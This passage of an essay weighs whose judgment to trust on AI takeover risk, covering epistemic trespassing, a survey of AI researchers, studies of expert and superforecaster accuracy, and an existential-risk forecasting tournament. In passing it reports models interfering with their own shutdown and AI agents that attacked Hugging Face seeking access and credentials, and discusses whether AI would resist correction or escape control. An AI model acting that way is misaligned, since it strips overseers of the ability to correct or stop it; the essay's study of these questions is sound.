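| Question | Fields it needs | What someone would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Can people build a machine that does human-level intellectual work? | Brain science, machine learning | Whether such work depends on having a body, or on learning the way the cortex does |
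| How soon could they build it? | Machine learning, economics | How much larger models improve, and who will pay for them |
| Would it have a reason to resist correction? | Decision theory, machine learning, brain science | Which goals training produces, and when those goals favour staying switched on |
| Could it get away with resisting? | Security, machine learning | Whether people would notice in time and could still lock it out |
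| Would companies accept costly safeguards? | Economics, machine learning | What a safeguard does to performance, and how competitors would respond |

Zador and Richards know brain science and a good deal of machine learning, but they don't specialise in security or the economics of AI companies. A decision theorist can prove what an agent with certain goals would do, but the proof doesn't show which goals training will produce. A security engineer may know how intruders avoid detection without knowing whether a machine would have any reason to try. AI-risk researchers work on several of these questions, but no one group has the expertise to answer them all.

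Narrow expertise is less of a problem for skeptics than for the people they criticise. An AI takeover requires several things to go wrong, and a skeptic has to rule out only one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that it requires four things, each with a 50 percent chance if the earlier ones have happened. The total probability is then about 6 percent. An expert who showed that one of the four had only a 1 percent chance would reduce the total to about 0.1 percent without knowing anything about the other three.

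So a neuroscientist could refute the case for AI risk using only neuroscience, for example by proving that no machine could do human-level intellectual work. None of the skeptical neuroscientists has done this, and Hawkins expects such machines to be built. Zador and Hawkins most firmly reject the idea that AI would have a will to dominate, but none of the questions in the table depends on that idea.

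### Whether AI risk is a field of expertise

AI-risk researchers also make claims outside their own field. Many of them compare training to natural selection, which favoured genes that spread and yet produced people who use contraception. They take this as evidence that a trained machine may pursue goals other than those its training rewarded. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely training resembles evolution, and an evolutionary biologist might object to the comparison as strongly as Russell objected to Zador's.

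Byrnes goes much further into neuroscience. He is a good example of how to work outside one's field, because he has learned a lot about the subject, and Marblestone takes his theory seriously but does not consider it proven. But a layperson who discounts Hawkins on AI safety should also discount Byrnes on the hypothalamus, at least until more neuroscientists have examined his work.

AI-risk researchers could reply that they are the experts on AI risk, and that everyone else is trespassing. Noahpinion's blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* questions this kind of ownership, using one of Ballantyne's other examples. Philosophers of religion complain that the biologist Richard Dawkins writes about God without understanding their debates. The blogger grants that these philosophers have discussed the topic at length and cited each other's papers, but asks why this makes them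 its owners, when clergy or sociologists may know as much about parts of it. AI-risk researchers have also spent years discussing a question and citing each other, but this doesn't show that they can answer it.

Doctors can learn from their mistakes because they find out whether their patients recover. AI-risk researchers have no such feedback on their central prediction, that a very capable AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, because a full test would be the catastrophe itself. Since that prediction has neither failed nor succeeded, the researchers differ from astrologers, to whom a critic might compare them. Astrologers make predictions that anyone can check within weeks, and they keep making them after they fail.

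Some smaller predictions can be tested. Researchers have measured how often models interfere with their own shutdown, and investigators have examined why the agents that attacked Hugging Face sought access and credentials. Ballantyne's definition also doesn't require experts to answer all of their field's questions, as long as they know which ones remain open. By that standard, AI-risk researchers have expertise in how current models misbehave and in the arguments about future ones, including which objections people have already answered. Nobody has shown expertise in predicting whether the catastrophe will happen.

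It is fair to criticize neuroscientists for speaking outside their field when they misstate an argument or overlook an experiment, because other people know more about those things. That criticism is much weaker when they give a low probability of extinction, since no one else has good grounds for a confident estimate either.

*Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that judges and jurors can often tell from a witness's credentials and track record whether the witness is testifying outside their expertise. This works when a recognised profession covers the question. It is harder to judge who is an expert on an AI takeover, because no degree covers it and nobody has a record of predicting one.

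### A survey of 111 AI experts

If AI-risk researchers know things that other experts don't, those experts may be skeptical because they have never encountered the arguments. Field's survey, published in 2025, tested this explanation. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10 percent). Most of the people he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also wrote to around 100 doctoral students and about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship he was taking part in. Two-thirds of those who replied were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

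He found two clusters of opinion. In one, people see AI as a controllable tool and tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the other, people see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives toward self-preservation and control. The beliefs within each cluster tend to go together, but many respondents probably held some from both.

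About 78 percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the paper's table gives 77), and 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. Because these figures add up to more than 100 percent, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A person can think that researchers should be concerned about a risk and still think the risk is small.

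Few respondents knew the vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21 percent said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term means that systems with different goals will tend to share instrumental goals. Another 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and a third were as unfamiliar with the alignment problem. Yet 51 percent agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, so a good number of respondents must accept something like instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

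People who knew the terms were somewhat less dismissive. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight," which means supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people, 15 percent thought we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for roughly 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. Familiarity was almost unrelated to whether people thought technical researchers should be concerned.

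Field suggests that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. The correlation can't establish this, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The safety researchers in the sample could also produce the correlation almost by themselves. Suppose 40 percent of 100 ordinary experts think the risks are overstated, whether or not they know a given term, and 20 of them know it. If the sample also includes ten safety researchers who all know the term and all disagree that the risks are overstated, then eight of the 30 people who know the term think the risks are overstated. That is 27 percent, compared with 40 percent of those who don't know it, even though learning the term changed nobody's mind.

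The survey also included an experiment that avoids this problem. Field randomly assigned each person one of four short passages to read and asked about their beliefs before and after. Three warned about technology, including one by Russell on alignment, and the fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Views moved slightly toward concern, but the data were too weak to show that the passages had any effect. This is some evidence, though not strong, against the idea that skeptics would worry if someone explained the argument to them. Only 87 people continued past the reading, and people learn much less from a few minutes with an excerpt than from studying a subject.

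Field's survey also found that the safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about some of the harder ideas in ordinary machine learning, so a skeptic could accuse them of overstepping their expertise on the engineering. He surveyed AI experts, not neuroscientists, so his results don't show whether brain researchers know the arguments for AI risk or whether learning them would change their minds, though Zador, at least, heard them directly from Russell.

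### Stating the argument before rejecting it

A layperson who discounts an opinion because it comes from outside the field first has to decide which field the question belongs to, and that takes some expertise too. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* makes a similar point against Goldman's tests. For example, someone might distrust an expert because of a financial interest without being able to judge whether the rival expert's interests are any less compromising. The paper concludes that laypeople who choose between experts in this way are doing something very like trespassing.

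It takes less expertise to check whether a critic has stated the argument in a form its defenders accept than to judge the argument itself. Readers can often tell from the defenders' replies. If the defenders deny making the claim and can point to what they did claim, the critic has probably rejected a different argument. Defenders can unreasonably reject every summary, so it helps to check whether they accept anyone's. A critic who misstates the argument may still be right that AI is safe, but the dismissal gives little reason to think so.

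Zador and LeCun's 2019 essay fails because it argues against a drive that Russell's argument doesn't need. Pinker's comparison of jets with eagles fails for the same reason. LeCun did better in the debate that followed, where he accepted the logic of the coffee robot and disputed only that engineers would be so careless. Hawkins partly passes because he described the dangerous behaviour correctly, but he thought somebody would have to design it. Richards's 2022 interview mostly fails because Byrnes never had in mind a single system that performs every task itself. The Noema essay comes closer, but it considers only extinction and not a permanent loss of control. Thorstad, the philosopher, passes because he specifies which assumptions of the shutdown proofs he doubts.

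## The case for trusting neither group on credentials alone

People who defer to either Zador or Russell assume that one group of experts can foresee what advanced AI will do. Others argue that neither group can, because expertise produces accurate predictions only under certain conditions, and questions about AI decades from now don't meet them. If they are right, the experts' credentials should count for very little, although their arguments may still be worth reading.

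### When experience makes a judgment reliable

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments are often flawed, while Gary Klein studied people with impressive intuitions, such as the commanders of firefighting companies. When the two set out to map their disagreement, they found that they agreed on most things. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) describes skilled intuition as a kind of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has learned. This can work only if the environment is regular enough for the cues to predict what happens next, and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

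Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers went through specific incidents with them and found a set of cues, including some that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A stock trader, by contrast, has few cues to recognise, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

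Kahneman learned early that feeling certain is a poor guide. As a young man in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. The training school's statistics showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he continued to feel sure.

James Shanteau drew a similar line between occupations in *Competence in experts* (1992). He argued that researchers disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different ones. Decision researchers mostly studied people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive researchers studied experts in fields like physics. Kahneman and Klein report that he found real expertise in astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges, chess masters and insurance analysts, but poor performance in experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel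 selectors and intelligence analysts. The occupations where he found expertise tend to have predictable outcomes, good feedback and stable subject matter.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor may be reliable on unpaid invoices and much less so on signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. So a layperson has to ask which tasks someone has had feedback on, as well as whether they are an expert.

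### Three experts asked about 2040

Suppose a magazine asks a neuroscientist, a machine-learning researcher and an AI-risk researcher whether AI will be able to escape human control in 2040.

Neuroscientists work in a fairly regular environment. Neurons behave much the same from year to year, and an experiment can prove a guess wrong within months. But all of this practice is with animals. No neuroscientist has watched a machine smarter than people and then found out what it did, so they have had no chance to learn which cues predict what such a machine will do.

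Machine-learning researchers get some of the best practice of any profession, because a training run produces an objective score and they can change one setting and try again. This should build skill at guessing how next year's model will perform. But the methods may change several times over fourteen years, and Shanteau associated moving targets with poor performance. Researchers who have always been able to retrain a faulty model also lack practice with faults they can't fix, and may come to feel that every fault can be fixed. Kahneman and Klein give the example of experienced firefighters who entered a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding on its supports, a kind of building they had not dealt with before.

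AI-risk researchers get quick feedback on some questions, such as how often a model interferes with its own shutdown, and none on a takeover. Some of the feedback may also mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environments" for situations in which people learn the wrong lesson from experience. They describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and since he didn't wash his hands, he infected them and made his predictions come true. AI-risk researchers may have the opposite problem. If a company adds safeguards after a warning and nothing bad happens, the outcome doesn't show whether the warning prevented a disaster, as the researcher may believe, or no disaster was coming, as a skeptic may believe.

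I would trust the machine-learning researcher most about 2027, but none of the three has had the practice to justify much trust about 2040. The environment may also be too irregular for practice to help. Kahneman and Klein ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The course of AI may likewise depend on a few company heads and governments, and studying brains or neural networks doesn't help predict their decisions.

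This argument is limited because Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition. Their conditions apply well to Zador's remark that the takeover argument is "puzzling" to a neuroscientist, because he is reporting how the argument strikes him. They don't apply to Thornley's proof about shutdown buttons, which a mathematician can check line by line. But someone must still judge whether real machines will satisfy the proof's assumptions, and that judgment has the same weakness as the others.

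### Tetlock's political experts

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist then at the University of California, Berkeley, ran the best-known test of long-range expert prediction. He followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for almost 20 years. Each expert rated three possible outcomes of an event from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10 (Collins, *Expert Political Judgment*). They might rate whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or grow stronger at the next election, or whether economic growth would be below 1.75 percent, above 3.25 percent or somewhere between.

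Accounts of the study differ on the number of predictions. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives about 28,000, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000. Both may be right, since three ratings for each of 28,000 questions would make 84,000.

In Tetlock's study, the average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than simple rules that always predicted more of the same. Kahneman and Klein write that the experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. But Collins, in his review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, concludes that experts are bad but others are worse.

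Kahneman and Klein infer that long-term political forecasting is impossible because history is too complex, and they treat it as having practically no valid cues. That seems slightly too strong. If simple rules beat the experts and the experts beat chance, there was some regularity to find, and the experts weren't making full use of it. This is common where cues are weak. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' judgments with those of formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the clinicians in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Unlike people, a formula applies weak cues the same way every time.

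A formula needs a body of similar cases and a measurable outcome, and AI takeover has neither. Even "more of the same" is ambiguous. It could mean that AI will keep improving at its recent pace, which implies extremely capable machines well before 2040, or that people will still be in charge, as they always have been, which implies that nothing will go badly wrong. AI-risk researchers and skeptics can each choose the version that suits them.

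Tetlock also looked for traits that separated better forecasters from worse ones. According to a summary by the Long Now Foundation (2007), liberals did no better than conservatives, and optimists no better than pessimists. The only consistent difference was in how people thought. Forecasters who drew on many theories and sources did better than those who explained everything with one big idea. Tetlock called the first group foxes and the second hedgehogs, after a line by the Greek poet Archilochus.

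A layperson can look for reliance on a single idea without knowing any neuroscience. Hawkins comes close to being a hedgehog when he infers from one theory of the neocortex that intelligent machines won't threaten us. So does anyone who infers human extinction directly from instrumental goals. But thinking like a fox is only a modest advantage. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) describes the better forecasters in this study as doing only slightly better than chance.

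### How far superforecasters beat experts

More encouraging results came from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, began in 2010. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. Each year it gave the most accurate 2 percent the title of "superforecasters", and they then worked together in teams. Their scores mostly didn't fall back toward the average the following year, as they should have if the superforecasters had merely been lucky, so at least part of their accuracy was skill.

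*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb, found surprisingly few studies that compared the two groups, and most of those had serious flaws. Many people had concluded that clever amateurs beat experts at forecasting. A leak to a Washington Post columnist had suggested that the best amateurs beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30 percent.

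The 30 percent figure depended heavily on how each side combined its forecasts. The analysts traded in an internal prediction market. The project gave more weight to volunteers with good records, then pushed the combined probability toward 0 or 1, because several people who each say 70 percent may have different evidence that together would justify more confidence. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 7 to 3 into 49 to 9, or about 84 percent. In IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), Leech and Yagudin found that when they compared forecasts combined in comparable ways, the volunteers' advantage fell to about 10 percent and was not statistically significant. The volunteers' simple average was notably worse than the analysts' market.

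The project's pool included thousands of ordinary volunteers, so the comparison didn't isolate superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company behind the superforecasters, has since said it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

The fairest available comparison used 217 questions about infectious diseases. Experienced forecasters were about 3 percent more accurate than the average expert, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best. The experts had volunteered to make forecasts, so they may have been better at it than most of their colleagues. Amateurs can also miss things that specialists see. From December 2021, US intelligence warned of an invasion of Ukraine, but on 18 February 2022, days before the battle for Kyiv, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave only a 15 percent chance that Russian troops would enter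 the city.

This evidence suggests that both knowing a field and practicing scored predictions help, so it doesn't support ignoring experts. Leech and Yagudin thought, with only 40 percent confidence, that knowledge of machine learning could matter a lot for forecasts about AI, but they didn't suggest the same for neuroscience. Tournaments have since put questions about AI directly to superforecasters and specialists. Outsiders can check forecasters' scores, so a layperson may be able to find one of the best forecasters but be unable to tell an outstanding neuroscientist from an average one. In that case, the forecaster may be the better choice even if the best neuroscientists are more accurate.

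### Neuroscientists predicting neuroscience

Political experts may be a poor comparison, since neuroscience is a laboratory science with regular feedback. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues tested neuroscientists on their own subject in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2024). They had neuroscientists write a second version of 200 abstracts from the Journal of Neuroscience, keeping the background and methods but changing the result, for instance from an increase to a decrease. In the test, called BrainBench, participants choose which version is real.

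The 171 neuroscientists in the analysis were right 63.4 percent of the time, when chance would have given 50. Counting only the answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on each item raised accuracy to 66.2 percent. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4 percent.

The models didn't answer in words. Luo and colleagues measured how surprising each model found the two abstracts. The measure, called perplexity, is

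perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(word i | the words before it)),

where t is the number of words or word fragments. A model that gave every word a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a more surprised model would have a higher one. Luo and colleagues counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. They found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts, and the models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they were also using the background and methods.

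The test was far easier than predicting AI in 2040. Participants could read exactly what the researchers had done, and one of the two results they were shown was correct. If neuroscientists are right about two-thirds of the time under those conditions, their standing as neuroscientists can't add much to a forecast about machines nobody has built. The scores don't show that neuroscientists know little about brains, because doctoral and predoctoral students gave about 40 percent of the answers, the false results were meant to sound plausible, and real results are sometimes surprising or wrong.

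The models' scores don't show that they understand the brain either. In a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on scientific text written backwards also excelled at BrainBench, apparently by picking up patterns in how methods and results go together. Predicting results may therefore not require understanding them, and a scientist who understands a mechanism may still be poor at guessing the next result.

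Luo and colleagues found that the neuroscientists were right more often when they felt confident, which Kahneman would not have expected from his army interviews. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with 405 questions from recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Many of the questions were not multiple choice, and experts got only about 20 percent right. But they rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on results they considered unpredictable to about 80 percent on those they considered most predictable. The language models scored between 14 and 26 percent, and their judgments of which answers to trust were mostly unreliable.

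This ability doesn't seem to extend to every field. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), experts' confidence and their familiarity with the subject had almost no relation to whether their ratings were correct (correlations of 0.06 and 0.01, respectively). Still, where experts do have a sense of what they can predict, a layperson would learn something by asking them about it. LeCun came close to answering that question in 2019, when he complained that nobody yet had a design for autonomous AI. If the lack of a design made the debate pointless, it also gave him reason to be less confident that such AI would be safe.

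More recent work shows how much feedback matters. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), from the company Edison Scientific, describes a test in which models read a series of biological results and estimate the probability that a hypothesis is true. The Brier score measures their error as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the hypothesis is true, 0 if it is false). If 30 percent of the hypotheses were true, always answering "30 percent" would score 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. The best general models did about as well as this constant guess, although they had presumably read a great deal of biology. Further training that scored models on their probabilities made them significantly better. These are machines, and the company was partly testing its own, but the finding that reading wasn't enough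 and scored practice helped fits Kahneman and Klein's second condition.

### Whether brain science can rule anything out

A neuroscientist could answer that all of this is about forecasting, and that experts don't need a forecasting record to know that something is impossible. A physicist can reject a new perpetual-motion machine without seeing the design, because no machine can put out more energy than it takes in. Leech and Yagudin also note that people often value experts more for explanations than for predictions. Engineers need geologists to help them design buildings that survive earthquakes, even if geologists can't say when the next one will come.

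This is a good answer where it applies. The physicist's rejection of a perpetual-motion machine is convincing even to someone who doesn't trust the physicist's intuition about engines, because the machine would have to break a law that covers every possible machine and has survived an enormous number of tests.

The skeptical neuroscientists have no law like this. The no-free-lunch theorem covers every learning algorithm, but it doesn't rule out a takeover. Zador's and Hawkins's claims are about how animals came to think and want things, and they don't settle whether a machine could come to do so in another way.

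AI-risk researchers have not proved that a takeover is inevitable, but knowledge of mechanisms can rule out some of the more extreme scenarios. Cells take time to grow and factories take time to build, so a biologist or an engineer can reasonably reject a story in which a machine that needs either one takes over overnight. This limits how fast a takeover could happen, but it isn't a finding about brains.

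Neuroscientists might still find an important limit on what AI can do. They could show, for example, that no system can plan years ahead unless it has learned by controlling a body. Because this claim would cover all learning systems, machine-learning researchers could try to build a counterexample, and a layperson could see whether they succeeded.

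## How well experts and forecasters have predicted AI progress

People have published dated predictions about AI since about 1950, so researchers can test general doubts about expert forecasting against past predictions in this field. *How We're Predicting AI* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) did this with 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed.

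Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts had made indistinguishable predictions, which seemed to show that knowing about AI didn't help people forecast it. In 2016 Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, noticed that their published data didn't sort people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and they agreed that they had made an error.

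The clustering at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that column, but it is hard to interpret. Someone who expects AI in two centuries has little reason to publish a prediction, so the collection probably contains too many people who expect it soon. Few of the predictions came with probabilities either, so nobody can check how well calibrated the forecasters were. A better test would choose the people first, ask all of them the same questions, and later compare their answers with what happened.

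### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran such a test from June through October 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change, biological threats or existential risk in general. Some accounts reverse these numbers, including a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. But that summary's own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the main AI question, so there must have been more than 80.

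The participants forecast in four stages. They worked first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams formed by merging these. In the last stage, each team saw another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout, and the institute offered money both for accuracy and for persuading others.

It is difficult to pay forecasters for accuracy on questions about 2100, and impossible if humanity goes extinct. For questions beyond 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. If the experts' median was 3 percent, for example, a participant who had predicted 2.5 percent would score better than one who had predicted 10 percent, whatever either believed about the risk itself.

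The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, but the median among the five who ranked in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring was 0.24 percent. Hadshar says there is some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, so a skeptic might prefer the lower figure.

But five people is a very small group, and people who are good at guessing opinions may be no better at predicting the end of the century. The superforecasters got higher reciprocal scores than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, which would be enough to explain their advantage.

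### The gap on extinction

The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar gives the following medians.

| What AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
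| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the two groups differed most on AI, but they differed on other dangers too. The median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent. People who were more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about nuclear weapons and disease, which suggests that part of the disagreement was about how fragile the world is.

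The superforecasters took the risk from AI seriously. They thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100, though only about half as likely to cause a catastrophe. When the institute asked how people would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid such disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share. These answers make it harder to cite the superforecasters in support of Richards and his co-authors, who objected to making the extinction risk a priority.

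Percentages this small may also be less reliable than they look. In a separate survey of the public, the institute found that people estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of a percentage. The effect on superforecasters was probably smaller because they are much more used to small probabilities, but nobody had measured it.

Four months of argument changed very few participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that this would be puzzling if participants had been methodically weighing faint clues about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when events are unlikely to embarrass them. The most worried participants fit this explanation. Their long-range forecasts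 about AI were extreme while their short-range ones were not, and they overestimated how worried other people were. People who are sure that nothing will happen by 2100 presumably face the same temptation, since events won't embarrass them for a long time either.

Participants have offered simpler explanations. Some said afterwards that the written comments were hard to follow and that feedback could take more than a week. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, was more worried about AI than most. He said the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the small fraction of participants he met, and he thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he dealt with.

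The organisers classified applicants as experts based on their publications and work history. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed for four months of debate about human extinction may have differed from those who left. The 3 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to what the whole field of AI thought in 2022.

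### What had happened by 2025

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of them give the best comparison of the two groups on AI. Three were about benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top secondary-school students. AI systems did so in July 2025.

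The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

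In 2022, both specialists and superforecasters expected slower AI progress than had occurred by 2025. The superforecasters were far off, and their forecasts were less accurate than the specialists' on every question.

How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four results are independent. On each question, the experts had given the actual outcome about two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the results are closely related, because the same improvement in language models raised all the scores. If the four questions effectively count as one, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1, which is some evidence for the experts, but weak, since a single better forecast could be luck.

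The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, but there they were further from the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot from the technology they study, in which case the AI experts may have done better mainly because AI happened to advance quickly.

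Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. So participants' effort or prior knowledge did make them better forecasters.

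Even so, the typical participant failed to beat two very simple rules, always predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which gave the rules some advantage. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, because individual errors partly cancel out. The median may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

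This result offers less guidance about AI than it appears to, because the tournament's resolved AI questions were about how capable the technology had become, while the neuroscientists and AI-risk researchers disagree mainly about what capable systems will do. Forecasters can extrapolate a test score from several years of results, but they have no such record for AI takeovers. A high score on MATH also doesn't show that a system is dangerous, since a program could solve every problem in the set without having access to anything it might damage.

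### Why accuracy didn't favour either side

To learn whose long-range forecasts to trust, the organisers divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved short-range questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the long-run risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Neither skeptics nor AI-risk researchers can therefore claim that the tournament's best forecasters shared their level of worry. The experts were more worried on average and did better on the four AI questions, but that doesn't mean the most worried experts were responsible for the group's better performance.

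A correlation of zero could mean that skill at forecasting the next two or three years has nothing to do with skill at forecasting the next eighty, or that 38 questions are too few to measure skill well. Suppose the true correlation is 0.2, but only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflects skill and the rest is luck. The observed correlation would then be about 0.2 × √0.25, or 0.1, which is hard to tell from zero with 169 people. The result is therefore a reason to withhold judgment on whether a connection exists.

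The best explanation may be that the two sides hadn't disagreed much about the near future. The organisers compared the participants most worried about AI with those least worried, and found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-range questions. If two people both give an event a 40 percent chance, its outcome can't favour one of them over the other.

Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence of which group had better judged the risk from AI. The superforecasters gave a 99.62 percent probability that AI would not cause human extinction by then, and the AI experts gave 97 percent, so survival would favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1. Alexander notes that everyone in the tournament could see this. After reading the results, he lowered his own estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33 percent to between 20 and 25 percent, which he described as the lowest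 he could intuitively accept.

### Eleven worried people and eleven skeptics

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller follow-up study that covered only AI. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, and asked them to work out why they disagreed. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The worried participants were all domain experts, recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and through the wider effective altruism community. The institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so neither group was a random sample.

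This time the question was about existential catastrophe, which covered extinction and any collapse that would keep the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, wrote forecasts and talked on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31 hours.

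The worried group's median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 percent at the start to 20 percent at the end, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent. The discussion explains only part of this small change. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of those said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

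The institute found moderate evidence that the two sides understood each other, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Unlike the 2019 essay, which argued against a drive that Russell's argument doesn't need, these skeptics could state the opposing arguments correctly and still weren't persuaded by them.

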